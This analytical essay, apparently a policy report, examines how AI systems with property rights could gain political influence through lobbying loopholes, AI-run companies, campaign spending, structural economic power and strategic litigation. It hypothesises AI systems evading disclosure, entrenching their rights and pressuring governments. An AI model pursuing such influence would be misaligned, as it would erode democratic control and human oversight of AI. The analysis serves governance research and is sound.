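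However, the duty to register applies only when there is a "lobbyist". The Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. If "individual" means a human being here too, a company whose software made all the contacts would have no lobbyists and would not have to register. It could send tailored arguments to every congressional office each week without appearing in the public record. A court might decide that the employee who set up the software was making the contacts, but that employee could still spend less than 20% of their time on lobbying.

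The threshold also matters when people stay involved. Research and preparation count as lobbying time. If an employee spends 30% of her time on lobbying and software takes on half of that work, her share falls to 15% and she no longer counts as a lobbyist.

An AI system with its own money could also hire human lobbyists. The Act defines a client as a "person or entity" and limits that term to a closed list of individuals, companies, associations and similar bodies. A lobbyist working directly for an AI system might therefore claim to have no client under the Act. Congress could close these gaps by adding a few words to the definitions, and the change would probably survive in court. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules for political advertising, including most of those who struck down the spending ban. Until Congress acts, an AI system could do more through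 lobbying than through any other channel without anyone having to report it.

### AI-run companies

An AI-run company with human shareholders is the easiest case. Because it is a corporation, or something the law treats like one, it could not contribute to federal candidates from its own funds, but it could ask its shareholders to give to a PAC. It could also spend any amount independently of candidates, since nothing in *Citizens United* depends on who inside the company chose the message. It could give any amount to super PACs and fund politically active non-profits, many of which do not have to name their donors publicly.

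The weak point is the protection the Court offered to shareholders who disagree. In *Bellotti* and again in *Citizens United*, the majority trusted them to defend their interests through "the procedures of corporate democracy", that is, by voting out the directors or changing the company's rules. The 1,000 members of Bayern's LLC have no such power, so a court might hesitate to call the LLC's advertisements their speech. But it would then have to explain why it didn't ask whether large public companies speak for their shareholders, who rarely know what the managers spend on politics.

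A company with no human members would have a weaker constitutional claim, since it could not use the argument about associations of citizens. An FEC rule treats an LLC as a corporation if it has chosen to be taxed as one, and a founder could make that choice before leaving. The company could then make unlimited independent expenditures, though its PAC would have no shareholders to ask for money and perhaps no managers either. If the founder made no such choice, the FEC would treat the LLC as a partnership and count its contributions against each partner's personal limit. It is unclear how that rule would apply to a memberless LLC, which has no partners.

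Even so, the third case may not differ much from the second in practice. Officials would have to notice that the company had no members and decide to act on it. The company could then argue that Congress has not forbidden its spending. The ban on spending by foreign nationals would not help officials if the company was formed and based in the United States.

### Whether AI output is protected speech

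A legislature that banned AI systems from buying political advertisements would eventually have to defend the ban in court, which would be easier if what an AI system writes does not count as speech under the Constitution. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the proposal for economic rights, is a leading advocate of that view.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that what an AI system writes is no one's speech. The system has no First Amendment rights. The company that made it usually cannot predict what it will write, and may know nothing about the subject, so he denies that the company is communicating when the system answers a question. Users speak when they type a prompt, and again if they publish the answer as their own, but the answer itself is not their speech. Salib concludes that the government should have more room to regulate AI outputs than it has to regulate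 human speech. This is consistent with his position on economic rights, because an AI system could own property and make contracts without gaining any right to campaign.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue for protecting AI output. They agree that AI programs currently have no constitutional rights. The companies that make the programs may have some claim, they argue, but users have a stronger one, because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to express themselves. The Supreme Court recognised a right to receive in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Americans had a right to read the material even though foreign governments had no First Amendment right to send it. *Bellotti* also supports this argument.

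The case for a listener's right is weaker when a voter sees an AI system's advertisement during a football match than when someone asks a chatbot a question, because the voter has not chosen to hear the message. Even so, the Supreme Court protected advertising that nobody had requested in both *Bellotti* and *Citizens United*. But courts have also upheld the ban on campaign spending by most foreign nationals, even though some Americans would like to hear from them, which is good evidence that a listener's interest does not always create a right for the spender.

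The main court ruling so far came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia replied that listeners' rights derive from a human speaker's, and that the outputs were only "probabilistic computations". In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

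In a footnote, Judge Conway added that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners charged people to hear him talk. The company responded that three sentences in a humorous footnote about a cat had nothing to do with listeners' rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls Conway's footnote a straw man, because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and the real question is whose. The company could have claimed the words as its own, since companies have free-speech rights. Goldman suggests it didn't so that it could still argue in other lawsuits that it is not the publisher.

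That option matters for AI-run companies, because a company that pays for an advertisement written by an AI system can claim the message as its own. To apply there, Salib's argument would have to extend from chatbots to companies whose human owners and managers did not choose the words, and Justice Barrett's question suggests how a court might extend it. An AI system that owned its own money would have no company to speak for it, but it could give the money to a group run by humans. The group's advertisements would be human speech, and the group might argue that a ban on the gift interfered with that speech.

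*The Listener’s First Amendment* notes that *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts have taken different approaches. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia case in which a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. OpenAI won, partly because the judge applied the constitutional rule that protects people who criticise public figures. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that the judge saw a personalised feed as "a mirror" of the user's interests, not as the platform's own speech. On that view, an operator's First Amendment claim gets weaker the more its algorithm acts without carrying a message from the operator.

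More decisions are likely soon. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, cites a count of nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. Capriel's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (2026) reports that in one of them, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. Civil liberties groups worry about what the government could do if courts reject such defences. EFF's *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) warns that officials could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) prefers treating AI output as speech to letting the government decide what AI may say.

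These are good reasons to protect what people read and write with AI systems, but they don't require giving an AI system the right to spend its own money on elections. None of these disputes involved an AI system that sought to do so. Still, if an AI company defending its chatbot won a broad ruling on listeners' rights, that ruling could later make a ban on campaign spending by AI systems harder to uphold.

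### Britain and Canada

Premise 2 is weaker in countries whose courts accept equality as a reason to limit political spending. In Britain, a political party may accept more than £500 only from a "permissible donor", such as a person on the electoral register, a trade union, or a company that is registered in the UK and carries on business there. An AI system is not on the list, so a party would have to return any donation above that amount. Campaigners outside the parties face a similar test, and a campaigner that fails it may spend no more than £700 on a national campaign. An AI system could therefore hardly spend at all in Britain, whereas an American court might decide that it falls outside campaign law and may spend freely.

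An AI-run company could still qualify as a British donor if it did real business, and there is no limit on the size of a donation. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and shareholders must normally approve political donations that exceed £5,000 in a year. In July 2025 the government proposed that a company should also have to show enough income from the UK or Ireland to cover its donations. This would stop a shell company that exists only to pass money to a party, but a profitable AI-run business would easily meet the requirement.

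Canada has banned company and union donations in federal politics since 2007. Only citizens and permanent residents may donate, and each may give a party at most C$1,775 in 2026. An AI-run company could campaign independently, but each independent campaigner could spend only about C$600,000 at the 2025 general election. Canada's Supreme Court upheld limits of this kind in 2004 because the wealthy should not be able to drown out everyone else, a reason the US Supreme Court rejected in *Buckley*.

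Neither country caps what a company may spend on lobbying. Britain's statutory register covers only those who lobby for paying clients, so a company whose own AI system wrote to ministers every day would not have to register.

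## How much wealth changes policy

Premise 3 of the conversion argument is that wealth changes policy. This is hard to show, for two reasons. Suppose an oil company gives money to a senator who then votes for drilling. The money may have changed her vote, or the company may have chosen her because she already supported drilling. Rich people also agree with everyone else on many issues, so they would get much of what they want even if their wealth had no influence. Most of the better studies are designed to get around one of these two problems.

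### Whose preferences become law

The best-known evidence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014). Gilens and Page collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile) and fairly affluent people (the 90th), counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

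The table gives their estimates of how strongly each kind of support was associated with a change in policy. A larger number means a stronger association.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered together with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that a policy change had about an 18% chance of being adopted when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. The opinions of middle-income people made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but only because affluent people happen to want them too.

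Critics dispute this conclusion on several grounds, including who counts as affluent. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn about that much. This definition of affluent therefore includes couples who do not fund super PACs.

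Another problem is that the groups rarely disagree. In *When do the rich win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data to compare what the majority of each group wanted. According to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), the affluent and middle-income majorities agreed on 1,594 questions and disagreed on 185. The middle got its way on 87 of those 185 and the affluent on 98, or 53%. Branham told Reason, for *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, that the difference was too small to distinguish statistically.

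Gilens and Page can fairly reply that a group's record of wins doesn't measure its influence, since the group may win because someone more powerful agrees with it. But when two groups agree this often, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, simulated data with the same overlap and gave middle-income people a real effect, a little over half as large as that of the affluent. In more than a fifth of his trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the effect of middle-income opinion as essentially zero.

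Gilens tried to solve the problem in earlier work by looking only at policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows how this approach can mislead. The following example uses four policies with made-up numbers.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the rich like more than the poor do | 20% | 30% |
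| B, which the rich like more than the poor do | 50% | 40% |
| C, which the poor like more than the rich do | 50% | 20% |
| D, which the poor like more than the rich do | 80% | 30% |

Suppose that in one pair of policies, support among the poor is 20% for the first and 50% for the second, and their chances of adoption are 30% and 40%. In another pair, support is 50% and 80%, and the chances are 20% and 30%. Within each pair, 30 more points of support among the poor go with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But when all four policies are combined, the average chance is 30% at every level of support, so the poor's opinions seem not to matter. This is Simpson's paradox, and Enns finds it in Gilens's data. When he looks at the public as a whole, policy does follow public opinion, even after he allows for the positions of interest groups.

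Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the example. B and C have equal support among the poor, yet B is twice as likely to become law. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns that a pattern like this is close to what people mean when they say the rich have more influence. Enns replied that officials don't know how far apart the income groups are on each policy, so something else must explain the pattern. They agreed that influence probably rises steeply among the very rich, and that these surveys cannot show this.

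An AI system with a fortune would have more in common with a billionaire or a large company than with an ordinary household, so the results for interest groups are more relevant. When Gilens and Page separated business groups from mass-membership groups such as unions, business groups together had nearly twice as much effect on policy, mostly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. A single business group had no more influence than a single membership group. AI systems that could set up and staff organisations cheaply might gain the same numerical advantage. However, the study covered only established groups and industries, and a new group would have to build a reputation first.

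### Access to officials

An owner of wealth who wants a law changed usually has to speak to someone who can change it. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested in an experiment whether money helps. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, asked 191 congressional offices, all from one party, to meet about a dozen of its members who lived in the district. All these members had given money to political campaigns. A randomly chosen third of the offices received an email describing the members as "local campaign donors", and the rest received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead.

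When the email mentioned donors, the member of Congress or the chief of staff took the meeting 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% when it did not. Someone senior took it 18.8% of the time when donors were mentioned, compared with 5.5% otherwise. Because offices were assigned at random, donors' habit of giving to their allies cannot explain the gap. The numbers are small, though. A member or chief of staff took part in about eight offices out of 64, compared with three out of 127. Donors met more senior people, but they were no more likely to get a meeting at all (52% of offices agreed to one, compared with 57% for constituents).

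The experiment does not show that the meetings changed anything. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices, and Congress never voted on it. But the email was a mild way to use money, since it gave no names and did not claim that the donors had ever supported the legislator.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Clerks have a legal duty to answer such requests, which may have left little for a donation to change. The finding may therefore not apply to access to legislators, who can refuse a meeting for any reason.

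Legislators also want things other than money in return for their time. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, which examines lobbying for foreign clients, names electoral support and policy information as two things they need. An AI system could supply the information very cheaply. It might estimate how a bill would affect each town in a district, or draft an amendment overnight for an office with only a few policy staff.

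### The return on lobbying

The most striking number in favour of premise 3 is the 22,000% return on companies' lobbying for a tax holiday. In 2004 Congress gave multinational companies a year to bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, used audited tax disclosures to compare what companies spent on lobbying for the provision with what they saved, and found that they got back more than $220 for every dollar. In total, 93 companies spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

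Even this large return is compatible with lobbyists having had very little influence, because the figures leave out what Congress would have done without the lobbying. If Congress would have passed the tax holiday anyway, the companies wasted their money, however much they saved. Raising the chance of success by about half a percentage point would have been worth $310 million (0.5% of $62 billion), enough to justify the lobbying.

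The researchers also studied a campaign that succeeded. A fair estimate of the average return would have to include companies that lobby for a tax break, don't get it, and lose what they spent. Stephen Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the return was normal, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure.

### Why companies don't spend more

If lobbying reliably returned 220 times its cost, companies would do far more of it. Federal lobbying spending in 2025 totaled about $5.3 billion by one count (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A separate count by OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks political money, passed $5 billion for the first time (The Hilltop, 2026). But the federal government spent about $7 trillion that year, so lobbyists received less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar the government spent.

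The economist Gordon Tullock noticed the same puzzle in campaign contributions in 1972. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that most contributions are a form of political participation rather than an investment. Individuals give most of the money, usually in small amounts, and for much the same reasons that they volunteer or go to rallies: they enjoy taking part and care who wins. Company PACs usually give a candidate much less than the legal maximum, which would be strange if a larger gift bought a better law.

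Ansolabehere and his co-authors also reviewed earlier research on whether contributions change politicians' behaviour. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary of the review, more than three-quarters of the studies were inconclusive or suggested that contributions had the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' parties, their own beliefs and their voters predict their votes much better than their donors do.

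Kalla and Broockman warn that these studies could still miss a real effect. If donors give most to legislators whose support is in doubt, the legislators who get the most money may vote with the donors less often than others do, even though the money helped. A legislator may also want to please a rich person who has never given her anything, hoping that he will donate later or at least not fund her opponent. A larger fortune could therefore bring more influence even in years when its owner spends nothing on politics.

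Lobbying has a similarly mixed record. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked lobbyists which issues they were working on and followed 98 of those issues for four years. Policy did not change on about 60% of them. Gilens and Page say the study found that resources had a modest effect, with outcomes leaning somewhat towards the better-funded side. Well-funded lobbies often fail because other well-funded lobbies oppose them, because officials have time for only a few issues, and because existing law already reflects the bargains that powerful interests struck in the past.

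Stopping a policy change is easier than making one. In the Gilens and Page data, interest groups took positions on 1,357 proposals. Most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. Even when both the affluent and interest groups strongly supported a proposal, it became law only 56% of the time. AI systems have no money of their own to lobby for economic rights before a legislature grants them. Once the rights are law, AI systems that own property would only need to prevent repeal. If Salib and Goldstein's plan to grant these rights turned out badly, humans would have the harder task of changing the law.

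### Charity as lobbying

Some spending buys political goodwill without appearing in any lobbying or campaign report. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi studied the charitable foundations of large American companies. When a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district, and its PAC gave more to the member. The foundations were also more likely to give grants to charities that had a politician on the board.

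The researchers estimate that about 6% of these companies' charitable giving may be political. That amount is 2.5 times what the companies' PACs gave and about a third of what they spent on federal lobbying. Because the gifts are charitable, taxpayers subsidise them.

The evidence shows where companies send their money but does not prove that legislators did anything in return. Bertrand and her colleagues did find signs of an effect on regulators in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021). Charities that had recently received a grant from a company were more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company, and in similar language. When these charities commented, the regulator's explanation of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

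An AI system with money could gain political influence without hiring a lobbyist or buying an advertisement. If it paid for a new hospital wing, the hospital's managers might speak up for it in good faith, and residents would have a reason to be glad it was rich. A ban on political spending by AI systems would probably not cover the gift.

### Structural power

Companies can also influence governments without spending anything. Structural power is influence that comes from a government's dependence on an actor's investment, taxes or services. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that it gives business a privileged position in every market economy. Company managers decide what to produce, where to build and how many people to hire. Officials can forbid some of these choices but cannot order companies to invest. If investment falls, people lose their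 jobs and blame the government. A finance minister considering a new tax will therefore ask how companies would react, even if no lobbyist has called. Companies do not have to coordinate to have this influence, since each one only has to look after its own profits.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). In their model, company owners reinvest part of their profits and take out the rest to spend on themselves. A tax on all profits would discourage investment, but the government could instead tax only the money that owners take out.

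In principle, a government can tax the money owners take out of their businesses heavily without losing their investment. An owner with $100 of profit, for example, might be able to invest it and have $110 next year. With a 25% tax on money taken out, she can spend $75 now or $82.50 next year. With a 75% tax, she can spend $25 now or $27.50 next year. She gains 10% by waiting in both cases, so the higher tax gives her no reason to invest less.

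Owners have reason to take their money out when they expect the tax to rise. If it is 25% now and they expect 50% next year, they can keep $75 now or $55 next year, so they will withdraw at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that governments can keep a high tax in place without owners' consent, but that announcing one leads owners to withdraw money before it takes effect. A government with an election coming may decide that it can't accept those withdrawals.

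Ireland shows how much dependence on a few companies can affect a government's policy. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid taxes from Apple. Apple challenged the order in court, and so did the Irish government, which did not want the money. Ireland lost in 2024. A handful of foreign multinationals pay a large part of the country's corporation tax, and the government had its own reason to fight the order because it wanted investors to trust its promises about tax.

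AI systems that own wealth would gain structural power if a government relied on them and could not easily replace them. If AI-run companies paid 40% of a country's taxes, the government would have to consider what those companies might do whenever it set a budget. The Windfall Trust essay proposes a tax on large fortunes. Although meant as a remedy for the AI systems' wealth, the tax would add to their structural power, because pensions and hospitals would depend on the continued success of the systems that paid it.

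How much political power AI systems gained from owning capital would depend on whether they could take their investment abroad. A data centre can't move, and the government can cut off its electricity, but its owner can build the next one in another country. The systems' power would also depend on competition among investors. When one human investor leaves a country, another may see an opportunity and take their place. If a few AI systems, or many copies of one system with the same goals, owned most of the capital, they might all leave for the same reason at the same time.

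Przeworski and Wallerstein's solution, a tax on the money owners take out to spend on themselves, would also be harder to use, because it raises nothing from an owner that reinvests everything. The government would have to tax profits directly, which discourages investment, or count some of an AI system's spending as spending on itself. Using its chips for its main goal instead of for paying customers might qualify, but a tax inspector would struggle to tell these uses apart.

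### A company with $10 billion a year

Suppose an AI-run company made a profit of $10 billion a year, nearly twice the $5.3 billion spent on all federal lobbying in 2025. If it spent 1% of that profit on lobbying, it would spend $100 million, about 2% of the 2025 total. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). At that rate Meta would spend about $24 million in a year, roughly a quarter of what the AI-run company would spend. Today's AI companies spend much less on federal lobbying. In 2025, OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and Anthropic $3.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

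The comparison shows that a single large company could afford to lobby on an enormous scale, but not what it would gain by doing so. Human-run companies with profits well above $10 billion could have bought this much lobbying years ago. That they haven't suggests that they expect the extra spending to achieve little, or fear how the public and their rivals would react. If one company tried to match everyone else's spending, the other side would probably spend more too, and officials would have no more time to hear from either.

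The lobbying total is also a poor measure of political spending. It leaves out charitable gifts and corporate election money. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* counts $646 million in corporate money for this year's federal elections, part of it from AI companies. The lobbying total may also count some money twice, because lobbying firms report what their clients pay them and companies that lobby file similar reports, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains. And because the total measures what people pay for human work, a company could lobby much more while spending less if software wrote its letters to Congress.

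No AI system is close to making $10 billion on its own, so a more realistic example is a large existing company whose owners gradually hand its decisions to an AI system.

### Which findings would apply to AI owners

Structural power would carry over to AI systems most completely, because it doesn't require the owner to vote, make friends or talk to anyone. A finance minister has the same reason to fear losing investment whoever owns the capital. The advantage of defending existing law would carry over too, since opponents of repeal only need to keep enough legislators from acting.

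An owner that does not die or spend on itself could also become richer than any human family. A fortune of $1 billion that grows by 5% a year is worth about $11.5 billion after 50 years if the owner spends none of it, but only about $2.7 billion if the owner spends 3% of it each year. A human owner's heirs may then have to divide it. Most of the lobbying campaigns that Baumgartner and his colleagues followed achieved nothing in four years, and an owner that could wait 30 years for a sympathetic Congress would have more chances to succeed than a chief executive who has to show results before retiring. Whether AI systems would be this patient depends on their goals and on how long they expect to keep their property.

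If Ansolabehere and his co-authors are right, human donors contribute to campaigns largely because they enjoy it and care who wins. An AI system might have neither motive and give only when it expected a result. It could then spend a smaller share of its wealth on politics than human donors do, while targeting the money more carefully.

AI systems don't get tired, which would help them with research, drafting and tracking thousands of bills, work that takes human lobbyists a lot of time. But if every congressional office received hundreds of well-written briefings a day, the staff could not read them all. They would probably rely more on people they already trusted, and an AI system would have few personal relationships with staff.

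The findings about affluent households depend most on their subjects being human. People at the 90th percentile vote, volunteer and give to campaigns more than poorer people do, and many of them live much as officials do. Wealth alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Kalla and Broockman stress that the legislators didn't know the donors in their experiment well, so social ties cannot explain the donors' better access. But the offices were told that the donors lived in the district, and would have assumed they could vote there. An email on behalf of a dozen AI systems with money might get a different answer, especially if voters disliked their representative meeting with AI systems.

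AI owners could hire people who have the political connections they lack. LegiStorm's *Congress and state legislatures 2025 in review* counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than the year before. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator brought in an average of 24% less revenue. Clients were evidently paying for the relationship as well as the lobbyist's knowledge, and AI owners could do the same if lobbyists were willing to work for them.

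## Going to court as a form of political influence

A company that lobbies to change a tax law has to win over a majority of legislators. If it challenges the law in court, it has to persuade a few judges, who must address its arguments even if they dislike the company. Their ruling on what it owes can determine what every similar company owes. Courts can also refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. Most private lawsuits affect only the people involved, but the right to sue gives an owner of wealth access to the courts that make these broader decisions.

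### What a litigant needs

To win a case, a litigant needs capacity, standing and a cause of action as well as the facts on its side.

| Requirement | Meaning | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The law lets this party bring a case in its own name | A ten-year-old whose neighbour takes her bicycle. She has a good claim, but an adult has to sue on her behalf |
| Standing | The party has a concrete injury that the court can remedy | A woman whose credit file contains a false entry that nobody else has seen. A statute may let her sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this is not a concrete injury |
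| Cause of action | A legal rule lets this kind of party sue over this kind of wrong | A baker who loses customers to a better bakery next door. His loss is real, but no law gives him a claim |

An AI system with contract, property and tort rights would have all three in an ordinary private dispute, such as one with a customer who refused to pay. In disputes with the government, owning property would mainly help with standing, because losing money to a rule usually counts as an injury. If a federal agency made data centres install expensive cooling equipment, an AI system that owned a data centre would suffer a real loss. But the main statute for challenging federal agencies lets a "person" sue, and its definition of that word lists individuals, companies and other organisations, so it is unclear whether an AI system could use it.

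The capacity to sue could also vary from state to state. Federal courts use the law of a company's home state to decide whether it can sue. For a party that is neither an individual nor a company, they generally use the law of the state where the court sits. An AI system with rights under Delaware law might therefore be unable to sue in Utah, while an AI-run company from Delaware could sue in both states.

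### How companies won constitutional rights

A litigant can use a test case, a lawsuit chosen to settle a legal question, to expand its rights. American companies have done this for more than two centuries. Winkler's *We the Corporations* (2018) starts with the Bank of the United States, a private company that Congress chartered in 1791. The charter allowed the bank to make contracts, acquire property, and "sue and be sued". Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights for AI systems.

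In 1805 Georgia taxed the Bank's new branch in Savannah. The Bank refused to pay, partly because it wanted the Supreme Court to rule on the tax. In 1807 a tax collector named Peter Deveaux took two boxes of silver coins from the branch. This was an ordinary property dispute, but the Bank expected to lose in Georgia's courts, so it sued in federal court, relying on a clause of the Constitution that covers disputes "between Citizens of different States".

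Chief Justice John Marshall agreed in 1809 that a company is not a citizen. He also thought that the charter did not give the Bank the right to sue in federal court, since Congress might have meant only state courts. He let the Bank sue anyway, because the people who made up the company were citizens and the clause existed to protect citizens from biased local judges. Winkler points out that Marshall never identified these people. If they were the shareholders, at least one probably lived in Georgia, which would have kept the case out of federal court under the Court's precedent.

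Congress still had power over the Bank because the charter lasted only 20 years. In 1811 a bill to renew it failed by one vote, and the Bank closed. Other companies kept the right the Bank had won. A legislature that gave AI systems rights for a fixed term could likewise let them lapse, but it could not repeal constitutional rulings the systems had won in the meantime.

The Southern Pacific Railroad ran a larger campaign. California put a special tax on railroad property in 1881, according to Bunk, a website about American history, and the company responded with more than 60 test cases (Winkler, in WNYC Studios' *How Corporations Got Rights*). It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress drafted after the Civil War to protect freed slaves and which forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. The railroad's lawyer, Roscoe Conkling, who had helped draft the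 amendment, told the Supreme Court in 1882 that the drafters had chosen the word "person" to cover companies. Winkler (2018), in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement*, finds no evidence that any of them intended this. The railroad settled the case before the Court decided it.

The railroad won its next case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), because state officials had wrongly counted its fences when they valued its property. The Court did not rule on the constitutional question, although many accounts say that it made companies into persons in this case. The statement that companies are persons under the amendment is in the headnote, which is a summary by the official who published the Court's decisions and has no legal force.

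The official had some basis for writing it. His report also records that Chief Justice Morrison Waite told the lawyers before they argued the case that all the justices thought the amendment covered companies. Waite later wrote to him that the decision had avoided the question, and let him decide whether to mention the remark. Winkler calls the headnote wrong, whereas Karlan, in *Me, Inc*, says the Court casually affirmed the railroad's argument. The justices probably believed that companies were persons, but stating that belief before the hearing did not make it a ruling.

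Winkler writes in another article, *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, that Justice Stephen Field rebuked his colleagues for avoiding the issue. Within three years Field had written opinions that treated it as settled, and Harkins credits him with embedding the corporate person in the Constitution. Winkler also cites a count of the Fourteenth Amendment cases that the Court decided between 1868 and 1912, regardless of who won. Of these, 312 were about the rights of companies and 28 were about the rights of African Americans.

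For some decades in the early twentieth century, the Court held that companies had property rights but not rights of personal liberty, including political ones such as free speech. Later courts, even some known as liberal, dropped this distinction. No legislature voted to end it, and Winkler stresses that companies never persuaded the public that they deserved individual rights. If AI systems followed the same path, they might gain political rights through the courts even without public support.

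But companies had an advantage that some AI systems would lack. Winkler finds that the Court usually based a company's rights on the rights of the people in it. Opponents of company power often insisted that a company was a separate legal person, because an unusual kind of person might have fewer rights. An AI-run company with human shareholders could use the Bank's argument, but an AI system that owned itself could not.

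Large numbers would help AI systems in court. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that a litigant with many similar cases can settle the weak ones and appeal the strong ones, so the resulting precedents tend to favour it. Thousands of copies of an AI system, each with its own contracts, would have many cases to choose from. A person suing over a single debt, by contrast, cares about the money and will usually accept a good settlement, even if a ruling would help others.

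### Lawsuits against regulations

Once companies had constitutional rights, they could use them against laws that cost them money. In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment* (2015), John Coates, a Harvard professor of business law, measured how often they used the right to free speech. He collected 423 Supreme Court decisions since 1946 on speech, the press and assembly, added federal appeals court rulings, and recorded what kind of party was involved. By 2015, nearly half of First Amendment challenges benefited companies and trade groups rather than individuals or other organisations. The companies' share began to grow quickly in the late 1970s.

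Most of these regulations had little to do with elections. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) mentions challenges to rules on automated phone calls, drug marketing, tobacco warnings and product labels. The Constitutional Accountability Center adds a dispute over the use of prescription records, which companies won in the Supreme Court in 2011, and one over Seattle's minimum wage law, which franchise owners failed to block.

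Coates argues that managers often bring such cases in their own interests, at the expense of shareholders, consumers and employees, and that the cases make the law less predictable. His count can't establish this, because it records who benefited but not who lost. Some rulings help both companies and the public. In the 1970s a consumer group won a First Amendment right to advertise, which let pharmacies publish their prices. Winkler notes that tobacco and gambling companies later used that right against laws meant to protect consumers. Atkinson (2022) describes how a broad reading of equal protection that corporate lawyers had promoted also helped people when it prevailed in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, an 1886 decision in favour of Chinese laundry owners in San Francisco.

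An AI system could wait for a sympathetic human litigant to establish a right and then claim the same right for itself.

### Lawsuits that deter and settlements that spread

A lawsuit can affect policy even if the litigant loses, because lawmakers elsewhere may not want to pay to defend a similar one. Philip Morris brought an international legal claim against Australia in 2011 over its law requiring plain cigarette packets. New Zealand planned a similar law but waited for the result. An arbitration tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015, and New Zealand did not bring in plain packets until 2018.

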